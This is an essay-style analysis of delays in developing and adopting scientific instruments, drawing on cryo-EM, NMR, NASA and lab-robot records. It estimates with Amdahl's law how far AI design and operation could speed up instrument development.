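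Manufacturers usually became involved after a user had invented and built the device, got results with it and published the details. They then made it more reliable and convenient, and produced and sold it. For 28 of the 36 major improvements that users developed, the commercial version worked on the same principle as the user's.

The power supply for early electron microscopes is an example of those other things. The microscopes needed about 80,000 volts, which their builders got by connecting nearly 40,000 battery cells. One laboratory filled a room with them and employed a full-time technician to look after them. A few specialists could work this way, but most laboratories would not have wanted to. An engineer at the American company RCA designed a steady power supply to replace the batteries, and RCA sold it as part of its first production microscope in 1941.

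Manufacturers can think of this work as the whole invention. One project engineer told von Hippel's team that an instrument was "all mine". The team then found three earlier papers reporting results from experimental versions, and a similar Canadian product. The engineer had known about them but thought them irrelevant because he had done the product engineering himself.

The time from prototype to product varied widely. In April 1954, physicists at Stanford reported that spinning the sample in an NMR spectrometer gave more detailed results. Varian Associates, a company with close ties to their laboratory, was selling a spinner by December. Programmed heating of gas chromatographs, which lets them analyze a wider range of substances in one run, took about seven years to get from an Oxford laboratory to the market. By then, other scientists had published more than 20 papers on the method.

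Part of the wait can be for a company to decide to make the instrument. At Perkin-Elmer, the company that later polished Hubble's mirror, a young chemist had trouble interesting his superiors in gas chromatographs because they had no optical parts.

AI could do much of the product engineering, such as redesigning the power supply, writing the control software and preparing the manual. It could also help laboratories build their own copies sooner. Von Hippel looked at major improvements to gas chromatographs and NMR spectrometers that took more than a year to reach the market. In all 13 cases with enough information to tell, other users had built copies in the meantime. But a company would still have to decide whether a market exists and find out how its product holds up in customers' laboratories.

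### Electron cryomicroscopy

The electron microscope was on sale by 1939, but biologists could not use it to see the atomic structure of most proteins until the 2010s. Electrons damage biological material, and the vacuum inside the microscope dries it out. Electron cryomicroscopy, or cryo-EM, deals with both problems by freezing the molecules in a thin layer of water and photographing them with very few electrons. Each image is faint, so a computer combines images of many copies of the molecule into one three-dimensional structure.

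The main parts of cryo-electron microscopy are decades old, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Development of Cryo-Electron Microscopy* (2017) recounts. In 1975 Joachim Frank published a way to align and average faint images. In 1981 Jacques Dubochet and Alasdair McDowall froze a film of water so quickly that it became glassy instead of forming ice crystals, which would have obscured the specimen. Dubochet's group used an improved version of this freezing technique to photograph viruses in 1984.

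Richard Henderson and colleagues produced the first high-resolution structure in 1990. They used a protein that forms flat crystals, in which millions of molecules are already lined up. They also had to use several microscopes around the world, because each had technical limitations. For molecules that don't form crystals, a computer has to work out the position and orientation of each one, which was beyond the computers of 1990.

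In 1995 Henderson calculated that about 10,000 images should be enough to show details of about 0.3 nanometers in a sufficiently large protein. Averaging that many images reduces random noise to a hundredth (1/√10,000) of its level in a single image. In practice, microscopes didn't come close to this for most proteins. Their digital cameras converted electrons into light before recording them, which added noise, so many researchers still preferred photographic film.

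Direct electron detectors removed the conversion step. Researchers were testing the detectors in microscopes by the mid-2000s, but they weren't widely available until 2012 and 2013. They were less noisy than film and fast enough to record a movie, so software could correct for molecules moving during the exposure. *New tools for automated high-resolution cryo-EM structure determination in RELION-3* describes how better image-processing programs arrived at about the same time. Before 2010, cryo-EM had shown details finer than 0.4 nanometers only in large, highly symmetrical viruses.

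The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of molecular structures, released 67 structures solved by electron microscopy in 2012 and 5,791 in 2024, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*. The annual number doubled about every 19 months up to 2019 and every two and a half years after that. In 2025, electron microscopy accounted for 45.3% of the structures researchers submitted, compared with 53.1% for X-ray crystallography, the older standard method (RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*).

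These figures give very different adoption times:

| End point | Year | Years since the 1984 virus images | Years since the 2012 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First high-resolution structure | 1990 | 6 | – |
| First year with 100 structures released | 2013 | 29 | 1 |
| First year with 1,000 | 2019 | 35 | 7 |
| First year with 5,000 | 2024 | 40 | 12 |

The first 29 years should count mostly as development rather than slow adoption, because for most of that time the method could not do what most users wanted. In *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, the structural biologist Helen Saibil recalls that many crystallographers dismissed the early work as "blobology". One saw an image on her screen and asked whether it had gone out of focus. The images were indeed blurred, though the crystallographers underestimated how much the method would improve.

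AI could probably have developed the image-processing programs sooner, although the computers of the time would have limited their use. It might also have helped someone realize earlier that sensors already used to detect charged particles in other fields would suit microscopes. Manufacturers would still have had to make the detectors and test them in microscopes.

### Shortages after the breakthrough

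Once cryo-EM worked well, there were too few microscopes. *Electron Bio-Imaging Centre (eBIC)* (2017), which describes the British national facility, reports that groups around the world were struggling with demand and that many biologists could not get access to the newest machines. Buying and maintaining a microscope was often more than a university could afford, according to Subramaniam's *The cryo-EM revolution* (2019). Governments responded with shared facilities. The first national facility in the United States opened in 2017 and, by the start of 2019, had supported more than 170 sessions for 28 institutions with a single high-end microscope.

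When access is free, users still have to queue. The plan for the British facility, *A national facility for biological cryo-electron microscopy* (2015), aimed to give users about 200 days a year on each high-end machine, with application deadlines every six months. A scientist who is ready at a random moment would wait three months on average for the next deadline, then wait again for the reviewers and an open slot. The plan included a faster route for some users.

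Trained operators were scarce too. Subramaniam calls the microscopes "finicky" and warns that buying one does not guarantee good results. The facility at the Van Andel Institute in Michigan requires beginners to complete 40 hours of hands-on work and pass a test before using its simplest microscope alone, according to *Best practice*. They can then request training on a more advanced microscope, where they learn to freeze samples and collect data automatically.

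Sample preparation has been the most persistent problem. The layer of water has to be thin enough to freeze almost instantly but thick enough to hold the molecules. *Cryo-EM Grid Preparation of Membrane Protein Samples for Single Particle Analysis* (2018) describes many aspects of preparing proteins as poorly understood and hard to master. Researchers try one preparation, check it under a microscope, change something and try again. These checks require frequent access to a basic microscope, and *CM01* (2019), on the facility at the European Synchrotron in France, reports that smaller laboratories often lacked the necessary equipment.

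These shortages have eased but not disappeared. *Unraveling atomic complexity from frozen samples* (2025) explains that the US national centers now offer free microscope time and training. But *An integrated workflow for structural virology with a 100 keV electron microscope* (2025) still lists sample preparation, travel and often lengthy waits among the obstacles. Its workflow uses a cheaper microscope with lower-energy electrons. If more laboratories could buy one, they could check samples without waiting for a national facility.

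### A simple device that took seven years

Cryo-EM's long history is not surprising, because it needed new physics, detectors and software, but simpler instruments can also take years to reach the market. DispenCell, a pipetting robot from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, places single cells into the small wells of a laboratory tray. It also records each cell's electrical signature as evidence that only one went in. Eric Meurville, a co-founder of the company that sells the robot, says the technology "isn't really all that complicated". EPFL's *Why do scientific discovery take so long to reach the general public?* reports that it still took seven years to reach the market, in 2020.

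EPFL doesn't break down the seven years, but other dates give a rough division. The Swiss Biotech Association's *SEED Biosciences SA* dates the company to 2018, so about five of the years came before its founding and two between its founding and the launch. Eighteen months after the launch, the company had about twenty regular customers (EPFL's *SEED Biosciences receives CHF 400,000 from FIT*). The robot therefore took two, seven or eight and a half years, depending on which start and end events are used.

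At least part of the work went into making the robot fit its users. According to EPFL's *Seed bioscience*, the team turned to an automated system because customers wanted to process many cells accurately. The designers also had to decide how people would operate it and how it would fit among a laboratory's other equipment. They wanted it to be as easy to use as a computer mouse. AI could produce versions of such a design within days, but the team would still need to learn from customers what to change.

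### Separating the causes of delay

Price, purchasing, training, software, support and confidence can all slow adoption, and they often occur together. An estimator can separate them by asking what users do when one obstacle is removed:

| Cause | Sign that it is holding users back | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Use rises when access is free | Find a cheaper design |
| Purchasing cycles | Orders cluster after grant decisions | Prepare applications and compare quotes |
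| Training | Trained users succeed where others fail on the same machine | Operate the instrument or coach the user |
| Software | Users collect data but can't turn them into results | Write programs and run the analysis |
| Support | Machines stand idle after faults | Diagnose faults, but not deliver or fit parts |
| Confidence | Scientists with access and training still choose another method | Repeat analyses and look for errors |

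Cryo-EM has dealt most clearly with the delays caused by software. The 2015 British plan described the programs as complex and often lacking clear controls and documentation. In 2019, Subramaniam reported that clearer instructions for each step had let scientists from neighboring fields use the method, at least where microscopes were available.

Delays from purchasing cycles are easy to overlook because nobody is working on the instrument in the meantime. If a funding agency decides once a year, a laboratory that wants a new machine waits six months on average for the next decision, and the supplier's lead time comes after that. The laboratory may avoid the wait for funding if the device is cheap enough to buy from its ordinary budget.

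### AI as programmer and operator

Many laboratories own instruments that they can't easily combine or adapt because nobody there can write the control software. *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (Xie, He and Castellanos-Gomez, 2025) tests whether ChatGPT can write it. The setup had a motorized stage and a meter that measured the current from a light sensor. ChatGPT wrote the code in small steps, and the researchers tested each one and reported the result before starting the next.

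The stage used an unusual communication protocol, so the researchers gave ChatGPT information from the manufacturer's manual. The finished program moved the stage back and forth and recorded the current at each point to produce an image of a test pattern. With small changes to the hardware, the same code mapped how a sensor's response varied across its surface, in a grid of 200 by 120 steps.

They then built an agent that worked without step-by-step help. It got code from the language model, ran it on the meter, and sent any results or error messages back to the model until the task was finished. The agent measured how the current through a light-sensitive resistor changed with voltage.

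This is good evidence that a language model can remove a programming obstacle like the driver program that delayed the London group. It is weaker evidence of how much time a model saves, because Xie and colleagues did not compare the model with a human programmer or test it with a group of inexperienced users. They also found the models of the time unsuitable for experiments that need decisions in less than a second, and recommended testing the code under human supervision. Models have improved since then, and the Maryland agent that set up an NMR spectrometer was doing a much harder job.

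If agents can operate instruments this well, scientists might no longer need training to use them. They would bring a sample and a question, and the agent would choose the settings, collect the data and explain the result. Cryo-EM offers some support for this, since much of its data collection is already automatic and simpler procedures brought in new users. A facility could test the idea by giving similar samples to trained users and to beginners with an AI assistant, then comparing the quality of the results and the staff time each group needed.

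The saving in calendar time could still be small. Suppose a new cryo-EM user spends one day a week on the 40 hours of training, which takes 5 weeks. Preparing a good sample then takes 26 weeks, waiting for a high-end microscope takes 13, and collecting and processing the data takes 4, for a total of 48 weeks. An AI operator that made the training unnecessary would reduce the total to 43 weeks, a speed-up factor of about 1.1. If AI also halved the sample preparation time by suggesting better conditions to try, the total would fall to 30 weeks, a factor of 1.6.

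Easier operation could lengthen the queue by attracting more applicants. A microscope with 200 days a year for users can handle 100 two-day sessions. With 150 applications a year, the backlog would grow by 50 sessions, or six months of work, every year. AI could offset part of this by preventing failed sessions. If 30 of the 100 sessions fail because of poor samples or settings and AI prevents half of those failures, the facility gains 15 useful sessions. It would still need another microscope to meet the rest of the demand.

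Training also teaches users to recognize a bad result. Someone who has never operated the instrument may have to trust the agent's interpretation, and agents have so far been better at taking measurements than at interpreting them. Keeping a few experts at each facility to check the results would require much less training than teaching every user, but those experts could become the next bottleneck.

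Users of the pipetting robot can isolate a cell at the push of a button, so an AI operator would have saved them little training and would not have brought the launch forward.

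## Calculating how much time AI design labor would save

If AI made design instant, the builders would still have to make the parts, assemble them and test the result. For the average NASA instrument, instant design alone would make development 1.9 times as fast. The speedup rises to between 2.5 and 4 times if AI also shortens the later work, and falls to 1.2 times if the total time includes several years of waiting and adoption.

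### The formula for consecutive stages

Suppose a project's stages follow one another without overlapping. The new length of each stage is its old length divided by its own speed-up factor, and the new total is the sum of those lengths. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

overall speed-up factor = 1 / (sum of each stage's share / that stage's speed-up factor)

where a stage's share is its fraction of the old total. If design takes 60% of a project and becomes three times as fast while everything else stays the same, the result is

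1 / (0.6/3 + 0.4/1) = 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7

A weighted average of the two factors would give 2.2, which is too high because the slow stage takes up a larger share of the new schedule than of the old one.

If only design changes, with a share d and a speed-up factor s, the formula becomes

1 / (1 − d + d/s)

However large s is, the result can't exceed 1 / (1 − d). This is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl formulated in 1967 for computers. Adding processors doesn't speed up the part of a program that has to run in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents, with the part of a task that still needs human thought in place of the sequential part.

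### Results for the average NASA instrument

The NASA instruments spent an average of 20.0 months in design and 22.6 in building and testing.

| Case | Design (months) | Building and testing (months) | Total (months) | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 20.0 | 22.6 | 42.6 | 1 |
| Instant design | 0 | 22.6 | 22.6 | 1.9 |
| Tenfold faster design | 2.0 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 1.7 |
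| Tenfold faster design, except for 5 months of reviews and waits | 6.5 | 22.6 | 29.1 | 1.5 |
| Tenfold faster design, no later overruns | 2.0 | 15.1 | 17.1 | 2.5 |
| Tenfold faster design, half the later work five times faster | 2.0 | 13.6 | 15.6 | 2.7 |
| Tenfold faster design with both later improvements | 2.0 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 3.9 |

Only three of these figures come from the records of Ringler and colleagues: the 20.0 months, the 22.6 months, and the 15.1 months that teams had planned for building and testing. The tenfold and fivefold factors, the half, and the 5 months are assumptions.

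The exact speed of AI design matters little. Faster design could save at most 20 months. Doubling the speed would save 10 months, a tenfold increase would save 18, and a hundredfold increase would save 19.8. Forecasters who disagree only about whether AI will design ten or a thousand times as fast as people should therefore expect almost the same delivery date.

A tenfold speedup is probably too low an estimate for some design tasks and too high for the whole stage. A neural surrogate made one detector search 9.5 times as fast, and Hill and Ryoo cite work in fluid dynamics where AI agents cut the time for each round of model development from years to weeks. But the 20 months run from the start of preliminary design to the final design review, so they also include reviews, negotiations and any waiting, which the records don't separate from design work. If these take up 5 of the 20 months and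 AI doesn't shorten them, the factor is 1.5.

Checking the AI's work could have a similar effect. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a September 2026 survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Among those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. If engineers spent a quarter of the 18 months checking output, the factor would again be 1.5.

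The result varies little between types of instrument. Instant design gives a factor of 1.8 for optical and X-ray instruments and 2.1 for those that sort particles by mass, for which building and testing took a smaller share of the time. Using the teams' original plans instead of the actual times would give too high a factor for the whole set, 32.2/15.1, or 2.1.

### CUBES and the effect of overlapping stages

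For CUBES, a spectrograph for the Very Large Telescope, design takes 44 of the 111 months in the 2024 schedule. If design were instant, the project would take 67 months, a speedup by a factor of 1.7. Counting from the contract lowers the factor to 1.5, and counting to delivery instead of acceptance in Chile raises it to 1.8.

These figures assume that building can't start until design ends, but the CUBES consortium cleared some parts for purchase during detailed design. When stages overlap, the formula works for the critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks, but not for the whole project. An estimator should therefore trace that path, shorten the tasks on it, and check whether another chain has become the longest.

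Suppose the optics determine when CUBES is finished. The consortium could order them 11 months into the 22 months of detailed design. Instant design would remove those 11 months, the 12-month concept study and the 10 months of preliminary design, so the consortium could order the optics 33 months sooner. The project would then take 78 months, a speedup of 1.4 times instead of 1.7. If the detectors determine the end date instead, the saving is 29 months and the speedup is still about 1.4 times.

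The NASA averages may hide the same effect, since they don't show how many parts the teams ordered before the final design review. If early orders were common, 1.9 is too high.

### Adding the years before and after

The 42.6 months in the NASA data run from preliminary design to delivery. Suppose, as an illustration rather than a measured average, that an instrument also spends five years waiting for funding before that period and three years between delivery and routine use. The total is then 96 + 42.6 = 138.6 months. Instant design would reduce it to 118.6 months, making the whole process only 1.2 times faster.

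Instant design saves 20 months in both calculations, so an estimate should give the months saved as well as the factor. In the longer count, halving the eight years without speeding up design would save 48 months, for a factor of 1.5. AI might help by finding neglected ideas, preparing applications or supporting new users, but funding agencies and laboratories would also have to act faster.

### The argument that physical work limits the gain

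In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the turbulence researcher Karthik Duraisamy uses Amdahl's law to argue that AI will speed up some sciences far more than others. He divides the obstacles to progress into five kinds: deep thinking, routine labor, experiments and data, infrastructure and money, and verification and regulation. AI mainly helps with the first two. If these account for 90% of what holds back pure mathematics, progress there could become ten times as fast. In commercial aviation, he estimates that AI can address perhaps 30% of the obstacles, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 1.4, because someone still has to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and convince regulators.

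Blekhman makes the same argument about biomedical research in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and generating hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. The rest of the time goes into things like breeding mice, recruiting patients and waiting 12 to 18 months for a grant.

The percentages in both essays are guesses or illustrations, but records for instruments show that design takes nearly half of the development time. AI design labor could therefore speed up an instrument project much more than Blekhman's biomedical project. The maximum speedup of 1.9 times is still far below the tenfold acceleration that some forecasters expect.

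This limit depends on the later stages taking as long as they do now. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that modern computers no longer satisfy the formula's assumptions, which include a fixed division between the parts of a program. Duraisamy acknowledges that his own calculation has the same weakness, because the proportions could change once AI passes some threshold, and AI might create tools that remove physical obstacles.

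One of Blekhman's examples shows that physical stages can shrink. The startup Capable announced that it could go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. The AI that designs drugs was only one of the six parts of its system. The company also built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganizing the laboratory, not from AI. That seems right, but it also means that much of the usual delay was waiting time that an organization could remove. Faster design gives organizations more reason to remove it. In the historical NASA schedule, halving building and testing would speed up the whole project by a factor of 1.4. Once design is ten times as fast, building and testing take up 92% of the schedule, and halving them speeds up the project by a further factor of 1.8.

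### How AI design could shorten the later stages

AI could prevent some rework cycles by finding design faults before anyone makes the parts. The factor of 2.5 in the table assumes that it prevents all 7.5 months of average delay in building and testing, but some delays have nothing to do with design. For example, most of the faults that GAO described in the Webb telescope came from handling and workmanship. If design faults caused a third of the 7.5 months, preventing them would raise the factor only from 1.7 to 1.9. But the planned 15.1 months presumably allowed for some rework, and AI might prevent part of that too. The records don't show what caused the delays, so nobody can say which effect is larger.

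AI could also design around slow parts if its search takes delivery times into account, but assembly would still have to wait for the next-slowest part. If one part takes 12 months and another takes 9, replacing the first with a part that takes 4 months saves only 3 months. Some slow parts also have no substitute, because they make the instrument better than existing ones. The Roman telescope, for example, could not have done its work with ordinary camera chips.

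Replacing prototypes with simulation could remove rounds of making and testing. In Forethought's paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect good simulations to replace many physical experiments in fields such as materials science and robotics, and they expect AI to get more out of existing data. The usual objection is that a simulation is only as good as the measurements behind it. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, DeBardeleben (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that AI does almost all computer-based scientific work better than people. Even then, reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. New measurements would become more valuable as simulation spreads, because they show where the simulations can be trusted.

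Both sides can be right about different instruments. A group building its fifth microscope of the same type has measured its lenses, mounts and cameras many times, so it could probably skip some prototypes. A group using a new detector material has no such data. AI can help by choosing the few measurements that would improve the simulation most, but someone still has to make a sample and test it. DeBardeleben adds that old test records are more useful if they include the calibration history and conditions of each test, so laboratories could prepare for AI design by recording these details now.

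Another possibility is to solve hardware problems in software. LIGO's researchers did this without new parts when they subtracted noise from recorded data and when they tested a neural network for controlling the mirrors. If AI could correct more hardware faults this way, cycles that take months would take days. This works only if the data contain the necessary information. LIGO could subtract the noise only because extra sensors had recorded its sources, and no program can recover light that a detector never collected. Designers can prepare for software corrections by including more sensors and adjustable parts than the instrument needs, though these add cost and can fail.

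### Robots and factories

AI that ran robots and factories could change the calculation most, because it would directly affect making, assembling and testing the instrument. Aarrestad and colleagues expect robotic assembly and automated quality checks to speed up production of particle detector modules. They also expect AI-controlled test stands to shorten each round of design, fabrication and testing.

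MacAskill and Moorhouse describe robots in 2025 as clumsy but improving fast, and expect AI to design better ones and manage the people who build them. They think industrial output could double every few years or even months once robots can make more robots and factories. Suppliers could then add machines quickly, which might eliminate much of the waiting in their queues. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the start would be gradual, since people would have to help build the first capable robots. An instrument begun in the next few years would therefore benefit less than one begun after such an expansion.

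Robots have so far done best at repetitive work. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes two early robot scientists. Adam chose and carried out its own experiments on yeast genes, and Eve screened chemical compounds as possible drugs. Both could reuse the same equipment and procedure. James Zou, a Stanford researcher who develops AI systems for science, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry. DeBardeleben likewise expects them to help most where samples, procedures and instruments can be standardized, and less at large facilities.

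A one-off instrument is a poor fit for such automation. Cai and colleagues point out that a wrong command can damage a sample or the equipment, and that nobody can reset real hardware or copy it in large numbers. Although an AI system can practice a software task millions of times, it can't practice on the only copy of a space telescope's mirror. Robots could still machine and inspect the instrument's parts and run routine tests.

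The table's factor of 2.7 assumes a moderate version of this future, in which half of building and testing becomes five times as fast. If that half took no time, the factor would be 3.2. For development to become ten times as fast, the average NASA instrument would have to take 4.3 months instead of 42.6. If design were ten times as fast, that would leave 2.3 months to make, assemble and test the instrument. The London group needed seven months after ordering parts just to get a first image from a benchtop microscope. So developing a single spacecraft instrument ten times as fast would require transforming suppliers and testing as well as design.

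### One instrument sooner or many at once

AI could also let people develop more instruments at the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* contrasts Amdahl's law with one that John Gustafson proposed in 1988. Gustafson pointed out that people with more computing power often take on more work instead of finishing the same work sooner.

Suppose a space agency delivers one instrument a year, and each takes the NASA average of 20 months to design and 22.6 months to build and test. At any time, the agency has about 1.7 instruments in design (20/12) and 1.9 in building and testing (22.6/12). If design were ten times faster, the same design capacity could produce ten designs a year. To build them all, the agency would need room for about 19 instruments at once in its workshops and test chambers. If it had room for only 1.9, it would still deliver one a year, although each would take 24.6 months from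 start to delivery instead of 42.6.

The other nine designs would still be useful because the agency could choose the best of the ten, which would give it a better instrument but not an earlier one. DeBardeleben illustrates the narrowing with an imaginary search for a material that survives extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, simulations reduce them to 40, the program picks six to make, and only two fit into the instrument schedule. Scientists may already be facing something similar. In the survey that Hall describes, 44% of them said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages such as physical experiments, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The respondents came from online panels, so they may include too many frequent AI users.

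Working in parallel can also finish a single instrument sooner if its builders try several versions at once. Suppose each version takes 12 months to make and test and has a 50% chance of working. Trying one after another takes 24 months on average. Making five at once gives a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one works after 12 months, but requires buying five sets of parts. AI design labor makes this approach more attractive because the extra designs cost little. But the calculation assumes that the versions fail independently. If all five rely on the same assumption and it is wrong, they may all fail, so the builders should make at least one version that doesn't rely on it.

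For science as a whole, the time saved would depend mainly on how many instruments build on earlier ones. At 42.6 months each, teams could develop about 28 instruments one after another in a century. In a decade, they could develop fewer than five at 24.6 months each, or fewer than eight at 15.6 months. If a century of progress required 28 instruments in a row, each based on what scientists had learned with the one before, a decade would be too short at either of the faster speeds. If most of the instruments were independent, teams could develop them side by side, and the limit would be the number of workshops, test facilities and trained users.

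### What the forecasters assume

Amodei's forecast of a tenfold or greater acceleration applies to the rate of major discoveries in biology, not to the time each one takes. He bases it largely on parallel work, because he thinks many of these discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another. He also argues that talent limits the rate more than experiments do, because the same few researchers often make several such discoveries, and because many could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took about 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

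This forecast is compatible with a speedup of only two or three times for a single instrument, since Amodei expects some unavoidable delay in hardware design. He also expects AI to find ways around physical and institutional limits over time, so he doesn't treat the shares as fixed. The weak point is capacity, because ten times as many microscope projects would need far more parts, workshops and laboratory staff. His argument about talent doesn't establish how quickly those could grow.

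MacAskill and Moorhouse start from total research effort. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work, they calculate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of progress. They raise the required growth to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. AI research effort grows ten-million-fold even in their cautious scenario, so they conclude that it would be far more than enough.

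The allowance for experiments is the most questionable step, because it assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for slow physical work. In the NASA calculation it can't, since making design ten million times as fast gives the same factor of 1.9 as making it a thousand times as fast. The case for the forecast therefore depends on shortening the later stages, for example with better simulations, better-chosen experiments and robots. It also depends on averaging across fields. If fields like mathematics and computer science supplied most of the progress, the forecast could come true while new instruments still took years.

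Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, puts more weight on the delay in testing. Its main example is the work of microbiologist José Penadés and his team, who spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. An AI system given the problem ranked the same explanation first within two days. According to the essay, starting with that idea would have saved the team years, but they would still have had to test it. The company expects the gap between ideas and tests to widen in most fields, and calls for more public investment in experimental facilities and automated laboratories. It warns that such laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster.

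In all of these forecasts, AI makes ideas and designs abundant, while physical work is slower to change. The forecasts differ mainly on how quickly society could expand and automate that work, which can't be determined from the records of past instruments.

*Nature* published an essay in August 2026 titled "Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools". If this claim is right, much of AI's benefit to science will come only after new tools have been built and tested and people have been trained to use them, and shortening those stages will be worth more than making design even faster.
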